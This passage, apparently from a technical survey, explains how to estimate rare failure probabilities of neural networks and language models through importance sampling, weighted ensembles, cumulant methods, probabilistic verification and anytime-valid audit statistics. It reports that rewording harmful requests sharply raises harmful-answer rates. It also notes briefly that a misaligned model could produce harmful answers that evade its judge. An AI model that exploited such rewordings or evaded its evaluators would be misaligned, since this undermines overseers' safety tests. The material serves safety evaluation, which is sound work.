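$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. A zero estimate has an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates from most of their methods with a formula of the form a·p̂^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, testing each target with values fitted to the others. The average losses after adjustment were:

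| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low.

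The adjustment also requires true probabilities, which a tester with a real model would not have. Parulekar and Liu therefore score the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε limits the penalty for a zero estimate, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

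The next table gives their average losses for the smallest and largest models. The recombination results include a correction to the original code that improved the method.

| Method | Equal penalties, 1 layer | Equal penalties, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more, 1 layer | Underestimates cost more, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 707 | 84,000 | 538,000 |
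| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last on the same benchmark, mainly because its zero estimates are now penalized. Of the two activation methods, splitting does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although the two nearly tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination does best at all three model sizes because it usually overestimates. An auditor who is mainly worried about missing a danger might therefore prefer recombination, but its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

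The penalty for a zero estimate depends partly on the chosen value of ε. With Parulekar and Liu's setting for equal penalties, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 330 when the true probability is 10⁻⁷, compared with 3 for a tenfold error. A larger ε would make importance sampling look much better. The ranking of the two activation methods changed little over most of a 10,000-fold range of ε.

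The reference probabilities are also uncertain. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion draws produce only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting was no longer consistently the best method under equal penalties. For targets with at least 2,000 hits, recombination did better on the two-layer and four-layer models. Splitting therefore has an advantage mostly on the rarest outputs, where the reference values are least reliable.

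If a plain Monte Carlo test of 65,536 random prompts produces no hits, the probability of a hit is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. An importance-sampling search that finds no hits gives no such simple bound, because the proposal distribution may have given too little probability to the prompts that produce them.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and varied the answer. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at random.

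| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is roughly the share of requests that have at least a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A request with exactly that chance has a 63% probability of producing at least one harmful answer in a test of 10,000 answers. The column does not show how often users would receive a harmful answer. The number of answers per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

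Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. Their proposal distribution is a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often.

The weight of each answer is a product of one factor per token, which makes long answers prone to weight collapse. If the altered model raises the average squared weight by 5% for each token, that average reaches about 17,000 after 200 tokens but only 1.6 after ten. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the altered model with the original and letting the original complete each answer. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests using the cross-entropy method.

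The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked on ordinary questions that could lead the model to flatter the user or invent facts. The benefit was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison with plain sampling omits the requests where harmful answers are likely to be rarest, because Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful. This removed 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to produce one harmful answer on average. Even at a true probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain answers would include only one harmful answer on average, so the relative error of the reference estimate would be about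 100%.

### Errors made by the judge

For an image classifier, a failure is usually a wrong label, which a computer can check exactly. Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, and people cannot read millions of answers, so Angell and colleagues use a smaller language model as the judge. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75.

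Suppose the judge misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones. The test then measures

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

When harmful answers are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model with a failure probability of one in a million appears to fail about 100 times as often as it does. More samples, importance sampling and splitting do not correct this error, because they only estimate more precisely how often the judge flags an answer.

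The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is especially sensitive to false alarms by the judge. To explain the whole 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 1.3 in every 10,000 harmless answers. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests a lower rate, because even if every harmful verdict for that model were wrong, a constant false-alarm rate would be only about 0.2 in 10,000. False alarms therefore probably do not account for most of the Llama result, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers.

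A person can often check the few answers that a judge flags, but missed failures are harder to find among the thousands of answers that passed. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, the estimate is half what it should be, which matters little if the tester needs only the order of magnitude. But if the judge never recognises a particular kind of harm, the test misses that whole part of the failure region. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that escape detection.

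### Sampling from the original model

Liu and colleagues' *weighted ensemble* method uses the original model rather than an altered one. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at fixed points. At each pause, the tester groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. The method then copies some and drops others so that the groups are about the same size.

The weights correct for this copying. Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. The method replaces the ten with 500 copies and reduces the other 990 to 500. The promising group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The final estimate is the total weight of the failing answers. It is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it less accurate.

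The method resembles splitting, but it keeps some unpromising answers and needs no Markov chain. The copies diverge on their own because the model continues each one with new random tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, and counted a story as a failure if a separate classifier rated it toxic. For one opening, about a million plain samples gave a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the tested methods used 14,336 samples. In the table, a gain of 2 means a method needs half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

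| Method | Runs with a zero estimate | Gain over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 91% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 6% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then toxicity score | 3% | 2.2 |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | 11% | 0.62 |
| Importance sampling with a learned guide | 13% | 0.47 |

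The plain Monte Carlo row follows from the failure probability. The gains for the two importance-sampling methods are computed from the published spread of their estimates, with a formula that also reproduces the gains Liu and colleagues report for their own method.

The best version listed almost eliminated zero estimates, but its positive estimates could still be far too low. Estimating the probability to within 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million for plain Monte Carlo. Grouping by toxicity score alone made the method worse than plain Monte Carlo, probably because the first few words of a story give little sign of how it will end. The model's activations seem to contain earlier signs of the ending.

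These gains are uncertain because they come from about 40 runs with very uneven results. The plain reference contains only about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per run. Two of the three examples in their main results had failure probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%. For these, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied between runs by about 20% of the reference value, while plain Monte Carlo would have relative errors of 19% and 16%. The third example had a failure probability of 0.25%, and the estimates varied by 27%, compared with 62% for plain Monte Carlo. The method therefore helped only with the rarest of the three failures, and each result comes from only five runs.

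### When the definition of failure changes

Another advantage of sampling from the original model is that the tester can change the definition of failure afterwards. For a different story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the samples, so that milder stories also counted as failures. This change alone raised the reference probability more than sixfold, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

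Importance sampling gave estimates within 8% of the reference under the original definition, but reusing the same samples under the wider definition gave estimates that were 58% and 61% too low. The proposal distributions had concentrated on stories that met the original definition and rarely produced the milder stories that met only the wider one.

The weighted-ensemble versions that used activations stayed within about 2% of the reference, while the version that used only the toxicity score was 14% too high. A tester can also reuse plain Monte Carlo samples without introducing bias. This matters for audits because people often revise what they consider harmful, and generating new samples from a large model can take a lot of compute.

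### Why the gains are smaller than on other systems

The reductions in sampling on text are modest compared with those in some earlier experiments. Importance sampling reduced the number of draws by a factor of 43 for traffic signs, and the altered traffic on a simulated highway reduced the number of tests by a factor of about 2,100. Those failures were rarer, with probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which left more room for improvement. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because an ideal proposal for the toxic-story test would reduce the number of draws by a factor of tens of thousands, and the best method reduced it by a factor of only 2.2.

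A more likely reason is that testers lack a good measure of how close a text is to failure. An image classifier's score usually changes smoothly as the image approaches the decision boundary, and a driving simulator can measure how close two cars are to colliding. But an unfinished answer may look harmless until a few more words make it harmful. Angell and colleagues get a larger saving of 10 to 20 times by changing the model, but this requires access to its weights. Their method was also less efficient than plain Monte Carlo on the toxic-story test, so its advantage may depend on the task and on how well the tester tunes the proposal.

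The models in these experiments are also much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or multi-turn conversations. Both involve many more tokens before the tester can judge the outcome, which would make large weights harder to avoid.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording to 0.28 for the most harmful rewording, a factor of about two million.

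The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but plain sampling confirmed that rewording has a large effect. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

With differences this large, a few prompts can account for most of the average failure probability. If one of 25 rewordings has a failure probability of 0.28 and the others are near 10⁻⁷, the average is about 0.011. A tester who tries only a few of the 25 will probably miss the one with the high probability.

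To predict the worst prompt in a larger set, a tester can start with the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at most u, written F(u). If n new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds u is

$$1 - F(u)^n$$

Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but splitting the set at random made the task easier than it would be in a real deployment. Nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, so the remaining prompts closely resembled the tested ones.

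This method also cannot predict anything worse than the worst tested prompt, because it estimates the share of prompts above that level as zero, however many prompts users will send. To predict anything worse, the tester must assume something about the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Extrapolating with extreme-value theory

*Extreme-value theory* studies the highest values in large samples. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains for forecasters. The theorem concerns the highest of n independent draws from the same distribution. Roughly, if the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, its limit must belong to one particular family of curves. A tester can fit such a curve to a small sample and use it to predict the maximum in a larger one.

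In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a test set, then use the highest values to forecast the highest such probability among the prompts in a much larger deployment. According to a summary by Anthropic, they estimated some of these probabilities by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. Angell and colleagues report that Jones, Tong and colleagues also used the probability of one specific handwritten answer, because repeated sampling took too much computation. If that answer is harmful, its probability is at most the total probability of all harmful answers, and it may be far lower.

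Suppose a tester measures the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts. The highest is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁵, so the probability rises tenfold when prompts become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a failure probability of about 0.1. But the slope of a trend fitted to only the ten highest values typically has an error of about 30%. A slope 30% lower would give a forecast of about 0.01, and a slope 30% higher would give about 0.8.

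The forecast also assumes that the tested prompts show what the far tail looks like. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a separate group that produces a harmful answer 90% of the time. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none from this group, but a million prompts would include about 20. The curve could therefore fit the tested prompts perfectly and still give the wrong forecast. Jones and colleagues leave three tasks to later work: testing how well each curve fits, checking whether the test set captures the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

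The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest building test sets from previous usage or small trial releases. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose questions probably change slowly, but much less so for someone seeking a harmful answer, who may keep rewording a request after each refusal. Sending the original xenophobia request 25 times would produce a harmful answer with a probability of about 3 in a million, according to Angell and colleagues' estimate. Sending each of the 25 rewordings once would produce one with a probability of at least 28%.

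Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest failure probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This would reveal gradual changes in how people use the model and provide more data on the tail. It could still miss a sudden change, such as a new way of wording harmful requests that spreads quickly among users.

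## Estimates computed from a network's weights

A network's weights, the learned numbers that multiply its activations, determine its output for every possible input. (They are unrelated to the weights in importance sampling.) The weights and the perturbation distribution together determine the failure probability. Calculating it exactly is impractical for all but very small networks, so researchers either approximate it or compute a range that is certain to contain it.

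### One unit

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed an approximation that uses no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out how the activations are distributed in each successive layer. It summarises each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness. A Gaussian distribution's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones show how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

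Consider a single ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its average output is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.399, and a similar formula gives a variance of 0.341. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21,000 draws to find the same average to within 1%.

Suppose that two such units have inputs with a covariance of 0.1. Each unit is active half the time, so the covariance of their outputs is roughly 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.0258. This shortcut is accurate only when the covariance is small. For the variance of a single unit, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. The method therefore calculates variances exactly and uses the shortcut only for covariances between different units. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related correction,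 the error no longer fell as networks became wider.

### From layer to layer

Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these outputs. The mean and variance of the sum follow exactly from the means and covariances of its terms. The sum is not quite Gaussian, but it gets closer as the number of units grows. The output of one ReLU unit has a skewness of 1.64, while an equally weighted sum of 256 such outputs, if independent, has a skewness of 0.10.

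Even this small skewness noticeably changes the probability of rare events. Such a sum exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about 0.20% of the time, compared with 0.135% for a Gaussian. Tracking third-order cumulants corrects most of the difference.

A layer of 256 units has about 33,000 distinct second-order cumulants, 2.8 million third-order ones and 183 million fourth-order ones. Each count grows as a power of the width, not exponentially.

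### The theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that their method beats sampling on sufficiently wide random networks. The theorem assumes n units in every layer, a fixed number of layers, standard Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weights and activation functions that are polynomials. To reach a typical error of ε, averaged over random networks, the two methods take time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(sampling)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(cumulants)}$$

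Sampling needs about 1/ε² draws, and each draw takes about n² multiplications per layer because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The basic version of the cumulant method needs about the same amount of computation. Storing the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which is possible from the third order upwards, reduces this by a factor of n.

The faster rate therefore applies only if ε is no larger than about 1/n. At width 256, sampling reaches roughly that accuracy with 65,000 draws. The theorem also requires that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

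At some accuracies the speedup is even larger. Tracking cumulants up to the third order takes time of order n³ and gives a squared error of order 1/n³. Sampling would need time of order n⁵ to reach the same error.

### Experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks, which the theorem does not strictly cover because ReLU is not a polynomial. They used about 2 × 10¹⁰ random draws per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat plain Monte Carlo at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain Monte Carlo by a factor of only 1 to 10.

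The gain over sampling shrank with depth. The compressed versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

These factors count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and they leave out redundant calculations that the current program still performs. When measured by running time on a GPU, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than when measured by operation count. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to inefficient code and expect more programming work to fix it.

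### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues created rare events by replacing the last ReLU layer with a test of whether each value exceeded 3. They tested 205 random networks, tracking cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain random samples.

With that many draws, plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of about 100% when the probability is one in 5,695, and the error grows as the probability falls. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, near two in a million. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 6 million draws to match that accuracy, which is more than 1,000 times the computation.

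The method outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. One alternative sampled the means and variances just before the final test and assumed a Gaussian distribution. Another also sampled the third-order cumulants, which improved the estimates but was still less accurate than calculating them from the weights.

At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating zero. That estimate has a relative error of 100%, which is lower than plain Monte Carlo's error here, but it would be the most dangerous answer in a safety test.

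### From random to trained networks

Unlike sampling, the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. At third order, doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by eight. Their experiments roughly fit this pattern.

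Narrow networks are also difficult, because a sum of few terms can be far from Gaussian. Suppose one unit of the credit model counts how many of the 30 features have moved in the harmful direction by more than 0.04, and the model refuses only when the count reaches 30. The count has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.64. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of reaching 30 is about 10⁻⁶⁰, but the true probability is 10⁻³⁰. Tracking more cumulants does not reliably help, and it sometimes made the estimates worse in narrow networks.

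The accuracy guarantee covers random weights but not trained ones, which is the most important limit for testers. Training selects weights that work together, so small errors that cancel in a random network may add up in a trained one. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. They successfully used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples.

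The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. In a robustness test, the tester chooses the perturbation distribution, so this is less of a problem than it is for an average over real applicants, whom the bank knows only through their records. ARC says its research programme still needs ways to handle both the structure of trained weights and real-world inputs.

ARC's interest in the problem comes from safety training. *Competing with sampling* considers training a model to minimise the probability of an output that a separate detector would classify as catastrophic. Training with random samples is extremely slow when such outputs are rare.

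ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as an early step. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on it, also for random networks, and offers a prize pool of at least $100,000.

The cumulant method gives the same estimate every time and, unlike plain Monte Carlo, provides no confidence interval, so an auditor cannot tell from its output how wrong the estimate is for the network under test. For now, checking the estimate on a trained network would require sampling, which is least informative for the rarest failures.

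### Bounding the failure region, then sampling it

Formal methods can rule out failures in parts of the input space. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed using these methods to narrow down where to sample. Their robustness property requires that, for a random pair of inputs no more than δ apart, the outputs differ by at most k times as much as the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε.

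Their algorithm first applies *abstract interpretation*, a software verification technique that replaces a program's exact behaviour with a simpler description covering everything the program can do. Working backwards from a violation, the algorithm produces a set of flat-sided regions that together contain every violating pair. It then uses importance sampling inside these regions to estimate how much of them violates the property.

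Sampling only from these regions can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the regions have a total probability of one in 10,000, and the true failure probability is one in a million. One draw in 100 from the regions then fails, so an estimate with a 10% error takes about 10,000 draws instead of 100 million. The search also cannot overlook a separate pocket of failures, because the regions contain all of them. But if the regions cover most of the input space, as they may for a deep network, sampling from them no longer reduces the number of draws.

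Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments, and their sampling step is impractical in high dimensions because it draws pairs and rejects those that are too far apart. If the 30 credit features were independent and uniform, two random applicants would be within 0.05 of each other in every feature only about once in 2 × 10³⁰ pairs. A practical version would have to generate nearby pairs directly.

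Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced the sampling with proofs. They represent the input distribution with a *generative model*, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. They divide the space of those random numbers into boxes and bound how quickly the tested network's output can change in each. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes that meet the requirement gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability that it holds. There may be far fewer random numbers than pixels, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of random numbers.

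### Guaranteed ranges

Other verifiers compute a range for the failure probability itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space into boxes and calculates bounds on the network's output in each one. A box counts as safe if the bounds show that every input in it passes, and as unsafe if they show that every input fails. The verifier splits the remaining boxes again. The failure probability is then at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most one minus that of the safe boxes.

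The number of splits depends on how many features the failure involves. If the credit model refuses when income falls by more than 0.04, halving the income range 20 times narrows the failure probability to within one in a million, regardless of the values of the other 29 features. If the decision depends on all 30 features, the boundary can pass through a huge number of boxes. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

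On one of the five-input ACAS Xu networks, the range for the failure probability narrowed from 0.17%–2.92% after ten seconds to 1.12%–1.75% after an hour. Another program took almost nine hours to find the exact value, 1.43%. Testing 10,000 random samples would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 1.7%. This interval is narrower and takes much less computation, but about one in 20 such intervals misses the true value.

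In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the splits by sampling points near the decision boundary and fitting a tree of simple rules to them, so that the boxes follow the boundary. On nine ACAS Xu networks, their method took between 47 seconds and 6.5 minutes, while simple halving reached the two-hour limit on all nine. For one network, they proved that the failure probability was at most 1.5%. About 200 plain random samples without a failure would support the same bound with 95% confidence.

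Li and colleagues ignored boxes below a minimum probability to save time, so longer runs could give narrower ranges. They acknowledge that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

### Splitting hidden units instead of inputs

A ReLU network has a simple formula once we know which of its units are active. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits the problem into cases by whether a hidden unit is active, rather than by the values of the inputs. This makes the method feasible for photographs with thousands of pixels, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so twenty such units can produce about a million.

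Their verifier gives a yes-or-no result. In these tests, it checked whether the network's answer stays correct at least 95% of the time under small Gaussian noise. Each case had a two-minute limit. The next table compares the results of the three verifiers, which ran on different hardware.

| What the verifier splits | Inputs | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, in halves | 5 | 6 layers of 50 units | ranges 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points wide after an hour |
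| Inputs, in halves | 7 | 1 layer of 10 units | answer in under 30 minutes |
| Inputs, in halves | 8 | 1 layer of 10 units | no answer within an hour |
| Inputs, along the boundary | 9 | 5 layers of 20 units | ranges 8 to 65 percentage points wide |
| Hidden units | 3,072 | 10 layers of 1,024 units | answered every case |
| Hidden units | 3,072 | 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | answered a third of cases |

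The seven- and eight-input tests used census data and asked whether a network treated men and women similarly. With four inputs, enlarging the network to 10,000 units hardly changed the running time, so input dimension was the main obstacle. Network size is the main obstacle for the verifier that splits hidden units, which answered 48% of cases on the ACAS Xu networks, compared with 92% for Boetius and colleagues' method.

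The results on photographs are less of an advance over sampling than they appear. In theory the verifier's answers are certain, but calculating the probability of each case exactly can take too long in high dimension, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by Monte Carlo, usually with confidence above 99.99%. Passing 180 plain random samples in a row would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that a network fails less than 5% of the time.

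Mangal and colleagues predicted that checking probabilistic properties would require combining symbolic methods with sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines them in another way, using samples to estimate the range of values inside the network and feeding these tighter ranges into a formal verifier. This gave answers on some competition problems that the best formal verifiers had left undecided. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at most a chosen fraction of perturbed inputs violates the estimated ranges. The number of samples required does not depend on how many inputs the network has, but reducing the fraction to one in a million takes millions of samples, about as many as a plain sampling test that finds no failures.

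## Audit procedures and what a passed test shows

Suppose an auditor has run the credit model on 3 million changed applications and it refused none of them. The claims the auditor can truthfully make depend on whose applications these were, which errors the changes represent and how the auditor decided when to stop testing.

### What clean draws support

If n independent draws around one applicant all pass, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that this applicant's failure probability is below 3/n. This does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

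A bank usually wants to know about all its applicants. Suppose it approved 20,000 people last year. The table shows what 3 million clean draws establish with 95% confidence, depending on how the auditor divides them among those people.

| How the auditor spreads the draws | Average failure probability over the 20,000 | Applicants who may have a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
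| All around one applicant | no useful bound | up to 19,999 |
| 10,000 around each of 300 randomly chosen applicants | below 1% | up to about 200 |
| 150 around each of the 20,000 applicants | below 1 in a million | fewer than 20 |

The middle row is weak because the model could fail on every draw for 1% of applicants, and a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none of them. The bottom row gives a much better average, but it includes only 150 draws per applicant, so a single applicant could still have a failure probability of almost 2%.

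The bottom row also covers only last year's applicants. Even if next year's applicants come from the same population, the bound on their average failure probability is 3 in 20,000, which is 150 times weaker. The model might always fail for some rare type of applicant who did not apply last year.

### When real errors differ from the tested ones

The credit test moves each feature by up to 0.05. If real errors reach 0.06, only (5/6)³⁰, or 0.4%, of real records fall inside the tested cube. The other 99.6% have at least one feature outside the tested range, so the test provides no direct evidence about them. The share inside would be 58% with three features instead of 30.

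Testing a wider range is safer but weakens the bound for real errors. If real errors stop at 0.05 and the auditor tests up to 0.06, only 0.4% of the draws fall within the real range, and the bound becomes 237 times weaker.

The bank's knowledge of its own errors also limits what the test can show. Suppose the bank rechecked 2,000 records to find out what goes wrong. A type of error that affects 0.15% of records has a 5% chance of not appearing among them. If that type doesn't appear and the model always fails on it, the model's failure probability in use is at least 0.15%, but no number of draws from a distribution based on the 2,000 records will reveal those failures.

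### Records that cannot exist

Independent noise can also break the rules that connect features. Suppose three of the 30 features are annual income, total debt and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, so the ratio is 0.40. A change of 0.05 on the bank's scales equals $10,000 of income, $5,000 of debt or 0.05 in the ratio. One draw might raise income to $58,000, cut debt to $16,000 and raise the ratio to 0.43. No such applicant can exist, because a debt of $16,000 and an income of $58,000 give a ratio of 0.28.

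Only about 5% of these draws have a ratio that matches the income and debt to within half a percentage point. If the 30 features include three separate groups like this one, about one draw in 10,000 is consistent in all of them. A test of 3 million draws then contains only about 300 possible records. If all 3 million pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for possible records is about 1%, not one in a million. A refusal could also be a false alarm about a record that no bank would receive.

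*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses nearly 400,000 real Lending Club loans with 28 features. It warns that unconstrained changes to the features easily produce unrealistic applicants and confound claims of robustness. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, distinguishes rules about which features can change, which values each can take and how features relate to one another. It found 13 studies that addressed all three. It also warns that badly specified rules can let invalid records through or exclude too many valid ones.

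The auditor can avoid most impossible records by changing only the source fields and recomputing every ratio from them. Fields that cannot change, such as date of birth, should stay fixed. The test should also combine errors that tend to occur together, because a single outdated record can cause several at once and make common a failure that would have a one-in-10³⁰ chance if the errors were independent. If nobody has written down the rules for which records are possible, *CaFA* (2025), a system for attacking models of tabular data, can infer them from the dataset.

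### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a model's failure probability is 3/n, so it has a 5% chance of passing n draws without a failure. If the vendor repeats the test with fresh draws until the model passes, the chance of a pass within 20 attempts is 64%. The same problem arises if the vendor tests 20 equally poor versions of the model and reports only the one that passed.

Checking the results during a test and stopping as soon as they are significant causes a similar error. If the tester checks after each of ten equal batches, an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a false positive about 19% of the time. If the checking continues indefinitely, a false positive is certain to occur eventually.

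*Anytime-valid* methods let the tester look at every result and stop at any moment. They treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the failure probability is below p₀, and bets that it is really p₁, which is smaller. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each draw:

$$\text{pass: } \times\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \times\,\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

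If the true failure probability is p₀ or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore declare success as soon as the stake reaches 20, without fixing the number of draws in advance.

For p₀ of one in a million and p₁ of one in ten million, the stake reaches 20 after 3.3 million clean draws. Each failure divides the stake by ten, and recovering from it takes another 2.6 million clean draws. A fixed-size test needs 3 million clean draws, so a test that can continue after a failure needs about 11% more draws when no failure occurs.

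### Two competing hypotheses

Many auditors look at early results and then choose cases they expect the model to get wrong. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what such an audit can establish.

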